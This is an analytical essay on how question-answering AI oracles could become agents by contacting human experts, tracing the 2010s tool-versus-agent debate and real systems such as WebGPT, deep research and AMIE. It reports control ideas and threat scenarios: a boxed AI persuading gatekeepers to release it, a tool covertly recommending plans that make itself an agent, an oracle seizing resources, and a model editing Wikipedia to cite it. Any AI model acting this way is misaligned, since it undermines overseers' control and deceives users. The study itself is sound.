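# From answering questions to consulting human experts: how AI oracles might become agents

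## What is an AI oracle, and when does asking a question become an action?

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A person decides what to do with those answers, if anything. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea appealed to researchers who worried that a machine far cleverer than people might act on badly chosen goals. They hoped that a machine that could only answer questions would do less harm.

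Such an oracle can draw only on what its builders have given it. Its answers might improve if it could look things up, and improve further if it could write to a specialist to check what it was about to tell its user. Here, "expert contact" means that a system sends a question to a human specialist other than its user and uses the reply. The idea that oracles will develop in this direction seems to have no founding text. Parts of it appear in a 2010s debate over oracles, tools and agents, and in the practice of companies that have since built question-answering systems.

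Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a patient who takes a certain heart drug can also take a certain antibiotic. A standard handbook warns of a dangerous interaction, but a small later trial found none. Rereading the two documents may never settle the question, because the answer could depend on information that neither contains, such as the doses in the cases behind the handbook's warning or the experience of a hospital that prescribes the two drugs together every week.

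### Oracles, tools and agents

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts powerful AI systems into "castes". In Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom's example of an oracle is the pocket calculator, which is already superhuman within its narrow field. One of Grace's readers suggested the industrial robot as an example of a genie and the automated trading system as an example of a sovereign. A system doesn't need great intelligence to belong to one of these castes. Grace remarks that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

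Bostrom saw little difference between genies and sovereigns, and he thought each caste could more or less emulate the others. For example, people who want a genie's results from an oracle can ask it for a blueprint and build the thing themselves. The castes differ in their approach to keeping the system under control. Grace suggests that the underlying differences are how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much say humans keep in what it does.

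Bostrom's chapter has a fourth caste, the tool. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, had contrasted a tool with an agent by describing each as a short program. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also score well. The agent's next line is instead "Execute Action A." For example, a route planner that shows a driver the fastest road is a tool, while a car that takes the road itself is an agent. More generally, a tool AI computes and displays options for a person, who decides whether to carry any of them out, while an agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal.

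Bostrom allowed that an oracle could internally be either a mere tool or a full rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* both disputed Karnofsky's view that tools would suffice. Yudkowsky's reply treats Karnofsky's tool as one sort of planning oracle.

Both programs in Karnofsky's contrast take the data, D, as given. A system that can add to D, for example by contacting an expert, must choose and carry out actions before it reaches the second line of either program. Opening the trial report is an action, and so is writing to a cardiologist. A system can therefore be a tool for solving the pharmacist's problem while acting as an agent to get the data it lacks.

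Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in an older passage that Grace quotes. He argued that every oracle needs goals to decide how to think and to plan how to acquire knowledge. He observed that a person who answers "7:30" when asked the time does not seem to want anything, but that person bought a watch and turned to look at it. The point is fair, but it does not make every oracle an agent in the world. A chess program searches purposefully through millions of positions without affecting anything outside the computer. Buying a watch does affect the outside world, but a system that can only compute cannot do anything equivalent.

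### What the 2012 analysis took for granted

In the peer-reviewed paper *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) identified four assumptions behind that analysis: the oracle sits in a box, meaning a single, physically bounded substrate such as a computer; its operators can reset it; it has access to background information through a read-only module; and its intelligence equals or exceeds a human's.

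A companion paper, Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), describes a physical box for the oracle, a Faraday cage, perhaps full of inert gas, surrounded by high explosives and enclosed in a concrete bunker. People communicate with the oracle only through text messages. Armstrong did not think this was enough, because an oracle could persuade people through text alone. He cites role-plays in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three out of five attempts. Five games with a ten-dollar stake are weak evidence about machines, but they show that the person reading the messages was the weak point of the design, even in its strictest form.

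Contacting experts affects the four assumptions very differently. The assumption of a read-only module no longer holds at all. Reading the handbook does not change it, but writing to a cardiologist produces a new document, the reply, whose contents depend partly on how the letter is worded.

A system that can send mail without leaving its computer is still physically boxed, but the box no longer limits whom its words reach. Even a strict oracle was never causally isolated from the world, according to LessWrong, because questions go in and answers come out. Contact with experts adds more channels, which lead to people who never agreed to serve as gatekeepers.

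The operators can still reset the machine, but the cardiologist will remember the exchange. Armstrong wanted a reset after every run because it stops certain long-term plans from forming. But if the system asks its question on Monday and the reply comes on Thursday, the reply is useful only if the system keeps its memory or the operator keeps a record. Armstrong also proposed asking several slightly different oracles the same question while preventing them from communicating, so that they could deceive people only by independently telling the same lie. This precaution is weaker if they all write to the same cardiologist, who could pass information between them.

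The remaining assumption is that an oracle has superhuman intelligence. Consulting human experts doesn't affect that, since even a superhuman system could lack a hospital's unpublished records. Kenton and colleagues drop the assumption anyway, so that they can discuss the systems of their time as well as future ones.

Their paper distinguishes language agents, which act only by communicating with people in text, from delegate agents, which act in the world, usually the physical world, on a person's behalf. They concede that the line is fuzzy, because someone could connect a language agent's output to machinery. Contacting experts also blurs the line. A system that has sent a hundred letters to cardiologists is still a language agent by this definition, because it has produced only text for humans to read. The medium therefore cannot determine when asking a question becomes an action.

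### Six steps of growing agency

Designs differ in how much the system chooses and whom its choices affect. The ordering below was devised for this discussion, not taken from the works above, and real systems may skip or combine steps.

1. The system answers from memory. It tells the pharmacist whatever it retains from training about the two drugs, and it will miss a correction that appeared last month.
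2. The system reads documents. It opens the current handbook, finds the trial, follows the references in both and reports that they disagree.
3. The system asks its user to clarify. What dose does the patient take, and does the patient have kidney disease? The conflict may vanish if the trial covered patients like this one and the cases behind the warning did not.
4. The system sends questions to experts whom the operator has appointed. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is answerable for it. Here it might be a hospital that keeps three specialists on a list, and the system can message those three and nobody else.
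5. The system finds and writes to experts of its own choosing. It might pick the trial's lead author, or a physician abroad who once published a case report on the same pair of drugs.
6. The system follows up, pays, negotiates or keeps inquiries running. It reminds the author who has not replied, offers a fee for a fresh analysis of the data, and asks several hospitals to report new cases for as long as they occur.

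An information-gathering action is any action that a system takes to learn something, such as running a search, doing an experiment or messaging a person. By that definition, the oracle starts to act at step 2, when it chooses to open one paper rather than another. A system can gather a lot of information just by reading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial run in which a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch was asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated the chance at 7 per cent and cited 212 sources.

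The blog's human author then sought second opinions from a rival system, which gave 8.8 per cent, and from a human forecaster with a strong record, who gave 5 to 10 per cent depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement proves little, since nobody will know the right answer for years and forecasters can share a mistake. But the example illustrates the steps clearly, because the machine did the reading while a person contacted the expert. A system at step 3 would ask its user about the kind of ambiguity the forecaster noticed before starting work.

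To judge whether asking a question is an action that should concern anyone but the system's designers, one can imagine that the system discards the answer and consider what effects remain. A search leaves little more than a line in a server's log. Asking a pharmacist for clarification wastes half a minute of their time, in a conversation they began and can end. If the system questions the trial's author, that scientist spends an hour on the reply, learns that somebody doubts the result, and may mention this to colleagues.

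By that test, asking becomes acting at step 4, where the inquiry first reaches someone outside the conversation. The change is greater at step 5, because the operator no longer chooses that person. Grace observes that directing a machine and letting it direct itself are broadly substitutes. The hospital's list of three specialists is a simple form of direction, given in advance. Without the list, the system has to judge for itself whom to ask.

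Whether a system at step 4 is still an oracle is partly a matter of taste. One could argue that the letter is only a means to the answer, as turning a page is. That argument is weaker at step 6, which involves a fee and a standing request that keeps producing reports long after the pharmacist has an answer. The answer is then clearly not the system's only intended effect on the world.

### Three things to ask an expert for

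The steps describe whom the system may approach and how persistently. They don't specify what it asks the expert for, and the possible requests differ quite a lot in what they require.

The system may need a fact that the published report omits, such as whether the trial's participants took both drugs at the same hour, and it could ask the trial's author. The expert doesn't need to know why the question matters or what the system intends to tell anyone, but the system must already have worked out which fact it lacks.

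The oracle may instead ask an expert to check something it has already concluded. For example, it might conclude that the handbook's warning rests on a single old case report, and ask a specialist whether that is right. The specialist can answer this more quickly than an open question, but may be busy and inclined to agree with the proposed answer.

Or the system may send its whole draft, such as "safe at low doses with weekly monitoring", and ask for a verdict. The specialist must then weigh the evidence, the advice and how the pharmacist is likely to read it, and probably needs to know something about the patient. The system can also start optimising for a favourable verdict. Counterfactual oracles, which earn reward only when nobody reads their answers, were an early attempt to keep an oracle from optimising for its readers' reactions.

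Deferral is a system's choice to pass a case to a human instead of answering it, so even getting an expert's verdict on the draft is not deferral. After a deferral, the cardiologist answers the pharmacist, whereas after expert contact the system does, and the pharmacist may or may not learn that a cardiologist contributed.

In the debate over AI safety, the oracle is the machine, but the word has other meanings in the technical literature that can mislead readers. In machine learning, it often means a person. A program that learns from labelled examples may be able to choose which examples to have labelled, and researchers call the person who supplies the labels the oracle. "The model queries the oracle" then describes a machine asking a person, the reverse of the sense used here. In software testing, DevelopSense's *Oracles* (2013) defines an oracle as "a principle or mechanism by which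 we recognize a problem". A cardiologist who spots an error in the system's draft would be serving as an oracle in something close to this sense.

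## Why would an oracle be given the power to gather information?

An oracle that can write to a cardiologist is harder to build and supervise than one that can't, so somebody has to decide that the extra power is worth having. Writers who expect oracles to acquire such powers have given reasons that support three separate claims: that a system gives better answers if it can act, that a system that acts is worth more to its owner, and that a system may end up acting although nobody intended it to. People often conflate these claims, but one could accept any of them and reject the other two, and they have very different implications for whether oracles will consult experts.

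### Karnofsky's case for the tool

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, saw no reason why an oracle should become anything else. A year before his 2012 post, he argued the point in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. They published the call and the emails that followed it as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky compared his system to Google Maps and sketched it as a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the highest score. It bases its predictions on a fixed set of data, too large for any person to process.

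Tallinn asked what such a system would do with a hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If the system favours futures in which it has the answer, he asked, what would stop it from taking over resources to finish the calculation or test the result? He also pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. His example was a loop that asks which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

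Karnofsky conceded that the loop would probably work, but he saw no danger in the prediction step itself, which only calculates from the data it has. The argument that this step would interfere with the world had never made sense to him, except for a program designed to rewrite its own source code or collect its own data.

An oracle that writes to an expert is collecting its own data, so Karnofsky's defence of tools doesn't cover expert contact, and he never claimed that it did. He even gave a reason to let an oracle collect data. When Tallinn suggested that the oracle could improve its own method of prediction, Karnofsky answered that the human method had come from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the program would not have. If he was right, a system confined to a fixed dataset will fail to learn some things, however well it reasons.

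Tallinn and Karnofsky never agreed. Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a chain of conditions: the first general AI will be a tool, it will have no side effects, and nobody will use it to build one that isn't a tool. He guessed that the chance of all this was below 10 per cent because so many things had to hold at once, and probably below 1 per cent given the rest of the evidence. Karnofsky thought the dispute had more to do with philosophy and with how people would use such a machine than with computer science.

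In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run that way. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best candidate answers with a score for each. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that default, observing that most software never consults anyone. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix without suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the few programs that talk to them, but designers leave humans out of the rest because consulting a person would be too slow or expensive, or would add too little.

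Yudkowsky also doubted that the tool was as simple as it sounded. Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and no system could examine every plan, so a planner needs a clever way to search. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that any position of the Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. To improve on human solutions of that kind, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky didn't call tools impossible, and he allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it was the obvious one or that it would let its builders avoid the hard problems of safety.

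Yudkowsky's reply mentions in passing something close to consulting a human expert. In some theorem-proving systems, a person suggests a route to a proof and the program follows it. He described these people as oracles for the program. He considered such arrangements exceptional and thought they occurred mainly where machines couldn't yet do something that people could.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the risks, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He dropped this guess about the experts once he knew the field better, but that did not settle whether people would build tools or agents. In a 2023 forum thread, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, contributors disagreed about who had been right. One thought that AI was plainly heading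 towards agents. Another thought that both sides had been fairly wrong, because systems had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected and yet were "extremely non-agentic". Products released since then have made the second opinion hard to defend.

### Does acting improve the answers?

Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* that every oracle needs goals. He reasoned that superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of everything a computer could print, so something in the machine has to steer towards them. A system that aims at good answers will also aim to choose efficient methods, improve its own code and acquire the information it lacks. Yudkowsky did not deny that someone could build an oracle.

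The argument is persuasive about what a capable oracle would do if it had a way to get information. If the pharmacist's question depends on doses that neither document reports, a system that is good at answering will treat those doses as worth finding, and it will use a search engine or a mailbox if it has one. But the argument doesn't explain why anyone would give it these tools. An operator could accept every step and still decide that the oracle should work with the library it has and report that the doses are missing.

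Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which first appeared in 2016 and which he has since revised, offers a reason to provide it. An agent can always decline to do anything except communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Every strategy open to the tool is therefore open to the agent as well. Let T be the set of strategies available to the tool, A the larger set available to the agent, and V(s) the expected quality of the answers under strategy s. Because A contains T,

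max V(s) for s in A ≥ max V(s) for s in T.

Where acting is useless the agent equals the tool, and where acting helps the agent can beat it.

Branwen calls the proof trivial and attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its drawbacks. Both conditions could easily fail for an oracle that can write to experts. A hospital's system might need to write to a cardiologist only 20 times a year, with little feedback on which letters were worth sending, so it could keep sending pointless ones for a long time. The horizon is too short if the pharmacist needs an answer in ten minutes and nobody will ever ask about that pair of drugs again.

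The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a hospital has to choose between two imperfect products. V also measures only the quality of the answers, so letters that waste the time of a hundred cardiologists don't reduce V unless somebody deliberately includes that waste in it.

The research Branwen collects in his essay is better evidence than the proof. He cites a theoretical result for a toy problem in active learning, where a program picks which examples a person will label. To reach an error rate of ε, a program that takes examples as they come needs on the order of 1/ε examples, while a program that chooses them needs on the order of log(1/ε).

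For example, suppose that the pharmacist's two drugs are safe together below some dose and dangerous above it, and that the system has to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need about a thousand case reports at random doses. If it can choose the dose for each question, it can start in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Ten questions are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. This takes fewer questions because none of them is about a dose that earlier answers have already settled. The saving would be smaller in practice, because real patients don't share one sharp threshold and real experts make mistakes.

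Branwen also thinks the choice of data matters because experts avoid the most stupid and disastrous mistakes. Records of their work therefore contain few examples of such mistakes, and a system that has learned only from those records may fail badly outside routine cases. If no competent physician has ever prescribed the two drugs together at a high dose, no case report will describe the result, but a specialist may still know why nobody does it.

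Many of his examples have limited relevance to oracles because the AI acts only inside the computer. He counts a neural network as acting when it concentrates on one part of an image, decides how long to compute or adjusts its own learning rate. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. His ranking of image classifiers by how freely they can get data is more relevant. He expects a classifier that can request particular kinds of images to beat one that can only query its existing dataset, and one that can search the web for the most informative image to do better still. He admits that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

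This supports letting an oracle choose what to read and ask, but it doesn't show that the oracle must send the request itself. The system could suggest asking the trial's author whether the patients took both drugs at the same hour, and the pharmacist could email the question.

### Does acting pay?

Passing a letter through the pharmacist takes time, and much of the economic case for agents is about saving time. Branwen invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor causes half of the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. As the machine improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the owner gains more by removing the person.

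The person may also become a source of errors. Branwen recounts that in advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Branwen adds that customers want results more than advice. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, he thinks, but the pressure for it remains. Eric Drexler, whose work is on Branwen's reading list, argued instead in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

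Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that employers have a strong reason to automate any job a machine can do about as well as a person, because the machine may also be cheaper and faster and make fewer errors. As machines become more autonomous, people get fewer chances to step in before something goes wrong. The owner of an oracle has the same incentive to automate, since they have to pay somebody to read each answer and act on it. Tallinn had argued to Karnofsky in 2011 that groups with competing oracles would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because he expected the first reckless group with such a machine to win outright. Sotala and Yampolskiy still list oracles among the more promising medium-term safety proposals, so they evidently did not think the incentive ruled oracles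 out.

A later argument on LessWrong starts from the premise that people ask questions because they assume the answerer doesn't already know what they need. A pharmacist who trusted the oracle enough would rather be warned about a dangerous prescription than have to think to ask about it. Making an oracle give such warnings would take very little engineering. A timer could ask it every minute what the pharmacist most needs to know, and whether that is worth an interruption. The oracle would still only answer questions, but together with the timer it would take the initiative, much as Tallinn's master program does.

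The timer lets the system act proactively towards its user but gives it no way to reach anyone else. Trust is also, to some extent, a reason against consulting experts. A pharmacist who trusts the system completely has no reason to want a cardiologist to check its answers, and the check is most valuable to someone who half trusts it. The argument from speed has a similar problem, because it favours taking slow people out of a process, and consulting a specialist adds one.

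### Byrnes's rule for oracles

Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, accepted that people would have an incentive to build agents but did not think this made oracles pointless. He reasoned that however capable a safe design is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful one by giving up some safety, so at some point people will have to agree not to. He thought they might as well stop at oracles, which could already deliver much of what they want from advanced AI.

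He thought that stopping there would also make the agreement easier to keep. He proposed the rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance, but it would be much harder for them to verify that an agent's impact on the world was low enough. A rogue employee could also easily delete the code that makes an agent ask for permission, while turning an oracle into an agent might take more work. If the oracle proved too weak, its builders could ask it how to design a stronger one and make the changes themselves.

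Byrnes labelled the post low-confidence. It assumes that someone has already worked out how to build capable, honest oracles, and he admitted that the barrier to converting one into an agent might be low or might not exist. Tallinn's loop suggests that it could be very low. In 2022 Byrnes added a note at the top warning that the post was old, had some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". Because the note doesn't identify the errors, it is a reason to be cautious about the whole argument but doesn't refute any particular step.

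The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that enough people will want an agreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejects the view that AI companies would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. He thinks many of those involved either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He is talking about AI in general, but the point also applies to a rule about oracles. A clear rule helps willing parties check on each other but does little about parties who never wanted it. One of Byrnes's commenters added that a company that had spent years upgrading a narrow system would insist that each upgrade was still narrow, and so outside any rule about AGI.

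The rule would severely limit contact with experts. Byrnes counted a system that sends emails as an agent. When a reader asked about a voice assistant that could call a hospital on request, he said it would definitely be an agent too. He thought an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection. Under this rule, an oracle could not write to three specialists on a hospital's list or look up last month's correction to the handbook, but it could still display a question for the pharmacist to send.

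### Agency that nobody intended

Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool might recommend that it be used as an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be to use the tool as an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. The tool might not state the plan openly. It might instead propose a complicated scheme that has this side effect, or one that leads people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice. Despite the title, the tool needs no desires for this to happen, because it only has to search through plans and score them.

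Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than the earlier one he had modelled it on, and his readers challenged it. One argued that a person who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would likewise not turn itself into an agent that makes paperclips for ever. The answer in the thread was that telling the tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. That seems right, but it was also conceded in the thread that this was a toy example, and that nobody yet knew how far it would apply to real systems.

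If the pharmacist asked how to find out whether the two drugs are safe together, a good tool might well offer to write to the trial's author. This is a small and fairly innocent instance of Armstrong's plan, since the offer appears on the screen and the hospital can refuse it. Another reader of his post called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation". That may be the most likely route, since a hospital that has approved 50 such letters may decide to stop reading them.

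Tallinn's worry that an oracle might act to test its own answer is more serious, because nobody would have approved the action. It also requires more conditions to hold: the system must already have some way to act, and it must either not have been told where to stop or ignore what it was told.

### Which of these claims does expert contact need?

None of the writers discussed here proposes that an oracle should contact human experts. Karnofsky set aside programs that collect their own data, and Branwen, who wanted such programs, focused mostly on how they choose images, experiments and computations.

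Contacting experts makes sense only if a narrow version of the claim that acting improves answers is true. Some answers must depend on things that a specialist knows and no available document contains, and the improvement must be worth the specialist's time. The system would have to judge whether it is for each letter. The pharmacist's question plausibly meets these conditions, but many others don't because the answer is already in the handbook.

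Even so, a person could send the messages. The savings in active learning come from choosing the right question, which the system can do even if a person sends it. The case for letting the oracle send its own letters therefore depends mainly on the drawbacks of having a person do it. Suppose that the oracle computes for five minutes, the pharmacist sends the letter four hours later, and the cardiologist replies three days after that. Letting the oracle send the letter itself would shorten the wait by only about 5 per cent, because the cardiologist accounts for nearly all of it. For a single question, that is a poor reason to give up a human check on outgoing letters.

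The case for letting an oracle contact experts itself is stronger at high volume. If the system handles a thousand questions a day and requests expert advice on a tenth of them, sending the letters becomes a job in itself, and the hospital will want to automate it. The economic argument for agency therefore does apply to expert contact, but more because automation saves labour than because it reduces delay. Cost is also a reason not to consult experts at all, since they charge for their time and an owner who wants quick, cheap answers may prefer an oracle that never consults them. Yudkowsky's observation that designers drop human advice when it costs too much or adds too little applies to the cardiologist as much as to the user.

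A hospital can deliberately give its system a list of three specialists to consult, so we can explain an oracle's contact with experts without claiming that agency arises unintentionally. Armstrong's argument is more relevant afterwards, when the system's best plan for improving its answers may be to ask for more specialists.

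## How far have real question-answering systems gone?

Most of the arguments for letting an oracle gather information predate any system that could do it. Such systems now exist, and together they have at least partly carried out all six steps, though not in the order listed. They contact shop assistants more often than experts such as cardiologists. How autonomous such a system is depends on who chooses the person it contacts, who writes the question, and whether anyone approves the message before it is sent.

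### Reading the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it stopped browsing, it had to write its answer from the passages it had quoted. The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, mostly to answer questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They then had people compare pairs of the model's answers, about 21,500 times, and trained a second model to predict which answer people would choose. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the second model picked the one it predicted people would like most.

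Evaluators preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative, because they used the same browser and followed similar instructions, whereas many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies. Evaluators also preferred the best of 64 answers to a single attempt 68 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may help partly because the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards what it found. If so, this is modest evidence that more searching improves answers, although writing 64 answers and picking the best would probably help even without more searching.

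WebGPT was also less cautious than GPT-3. On a set of trick questions, GPT-3 with one standard prompt replied "I have no comment" 49 per cent of the time, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. WebGPT's answers were true 75 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-3's but less often than people's. In one error, it told a questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Nakano and colleagues thought that giving a model live access to the web could put both users and other people at risk. For example, a model that could fill in forms might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it as a reliable source. Even if no human demonstrator did this, a model that stumbled on it during trial-and-error training would probably be rewarded for it and do it again. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, because it could only send queries and follow existing links, and was far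 too weak to get around these limits. They wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access, and suggested tripwire tests to catch such behaviour early.

The Wikipedia example also applies to letters. A system that is allowed to write to people can help create the evidence it later quotes. For example, it could ask a cardiologist a leading question and then quote the reply.

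### Longer searches, and questions for the user

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT mode that searches the web at length and writes a report. According to *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system asks clarifying questions before it starts and can take up to 30 minutes. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* describes a request for a report on how publishers could benefit from the fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. ChatGPT first asked four questions, including whether the user meant a legacy publisher or a digital-only outlet. Five minutes after getting the answers, it delivered a 4,955-word report.

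At its launch, deep research correctly answered 26.6 per cent of the 3,000 questions in a benchmark that ranged from ecology to rocket science. DeepSeek-R1, a rival model without web access, answered 9.4 per cent correctly. The gap can't be attributed to browsing alone, because the underlying models also differed.

Google's research agent can show its user a plan and wait for the user to edit or approve it before any searching begins, according to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a guide for developers. The user approves the inquiry as a whole, not each search within it. Google released this agent to developers in December 2025, and Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced a more capable version the following April in *Deep Research Max*.

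These assistants have since gained abilities that WebGPT lacked. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports in a later note that the system gained access to a visual browser in July 2025, as part of a product called ChatGPT agent. A visual browser works by clicking and typing, so the system is no longer limited by design to queries and links, the restriction on which the 2021 safety argument rested. Since February 2026, users have also been able to connect deep research to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other programs, and to confine its searches to sites they trust. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, accepts connections through the same protocol, so it now takes little extra engineering to get from a system that reads documents to one that hires people.

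### Phone calls to businesses

Google's search engine began calling businesses on its users' behalf in July 2025. Stein (2025), in *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*, announced that people in the United States could have it ask nearby pet groomers, dry cleaners and similar businesses about prices and availability. The user fills in a form about the service they need. Google tells users to expect a reply in about 30 minutes and to make any booking themselves. In November, Google (2025) described extending the calls to shops, to ask whether a product is in stock or discounted.

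A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that ordinary local search rankings determine which of the businesses matching a request get called (*Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI*, 2025), so neither the user nor anyone at Google picks them individually. The user must agree beforehand that Google may call businesses and share the details on the form. The article advises businesses to work on their rankings if they want these calls. If medical experts were ranked, they would presumably do the same, especially if consultations were paid.

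Google also calls businesses without a customer's request, to check opening hours and the stock of in-demand goods, according to its help page for business owners. It may also call or text to confirm that a firm's public profile is accurate. Of the systems in wide use, this is the closest to an oracle that phones people to verify its answers before giving them to users. Google limits repeat calls for the same information, avoids late nights and early mornings, and lets businesses opt out. It doesn't offer customer-requested calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

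The questions are easy in one important respect, because everyone knows who has the answer. A shop's staff know when it opens, so the system doesn't need to judge anyone's competence or decide what to do when two authorities disagree. The pharmacist's question would require both.

### Doctors who check a draft

Better data on what an expert's check adds comes from medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests a version of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, that questions patients but must leave all diagnosis and treatment advice to a physician. The system takes a history, asks further questions to distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second program checks every message for medical advice and can have the message rewritten up to three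 times. The system then sends an overseeing physician a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario was run three times by text, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, like AMIE, were barred from giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

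AMIE kept to the ban in 90.0 per cent of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7 per cent, and the early-career physicians in 71.7 per cent. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 per cent of cases, according to an automated comparison with the scripts, against 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the early-career physicians. The overseers accepted AMIE's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 per cent of cases. A review took about 40 per cent less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the experiment probably underestimates the clinicians, since it didn't replicate the way they normally practise.

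The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The independent raters approved of the overseer's decision in just half of the AMIE cases.

The overseers had only the transcript, the note and their general training, so the experiment tested a second reading of the same evidence. The result looks bad for expert checking, but the case for consulting a specialist is strongest when the specialist knows something the documents leave out, and a scripted scenario contains no such information.

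AMIE also didn't decide to consult anyone, because every case went to a physician the study had appointed. The physician took responsibility for what the patient was told, which was often in AMIE's own words. In the terms used earlier, this was a deferral in which the system also supplied a draft.

Researchers have since tested AMIE on real patients, with more care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a test in a primary care clinic at an academic medical centre. A safety physician watched each conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared their computer screen.

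Consumers can have an expert check an AI's answer too. JustAnswer (2024), which runs an online network of professionals, launched a set of ChatGPT add-ons that let users send an answer to a vetted expert and get back a "Trust Score". The company also announced a free version under its Pearl brand (VKTR, *New free service ensures AI answers are vetted by verified human experts*). According to Pearl's *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025), the network has more than 12,000 experts. Users of the add-ons read the AI's answer first, then decide whether to consult an expert.

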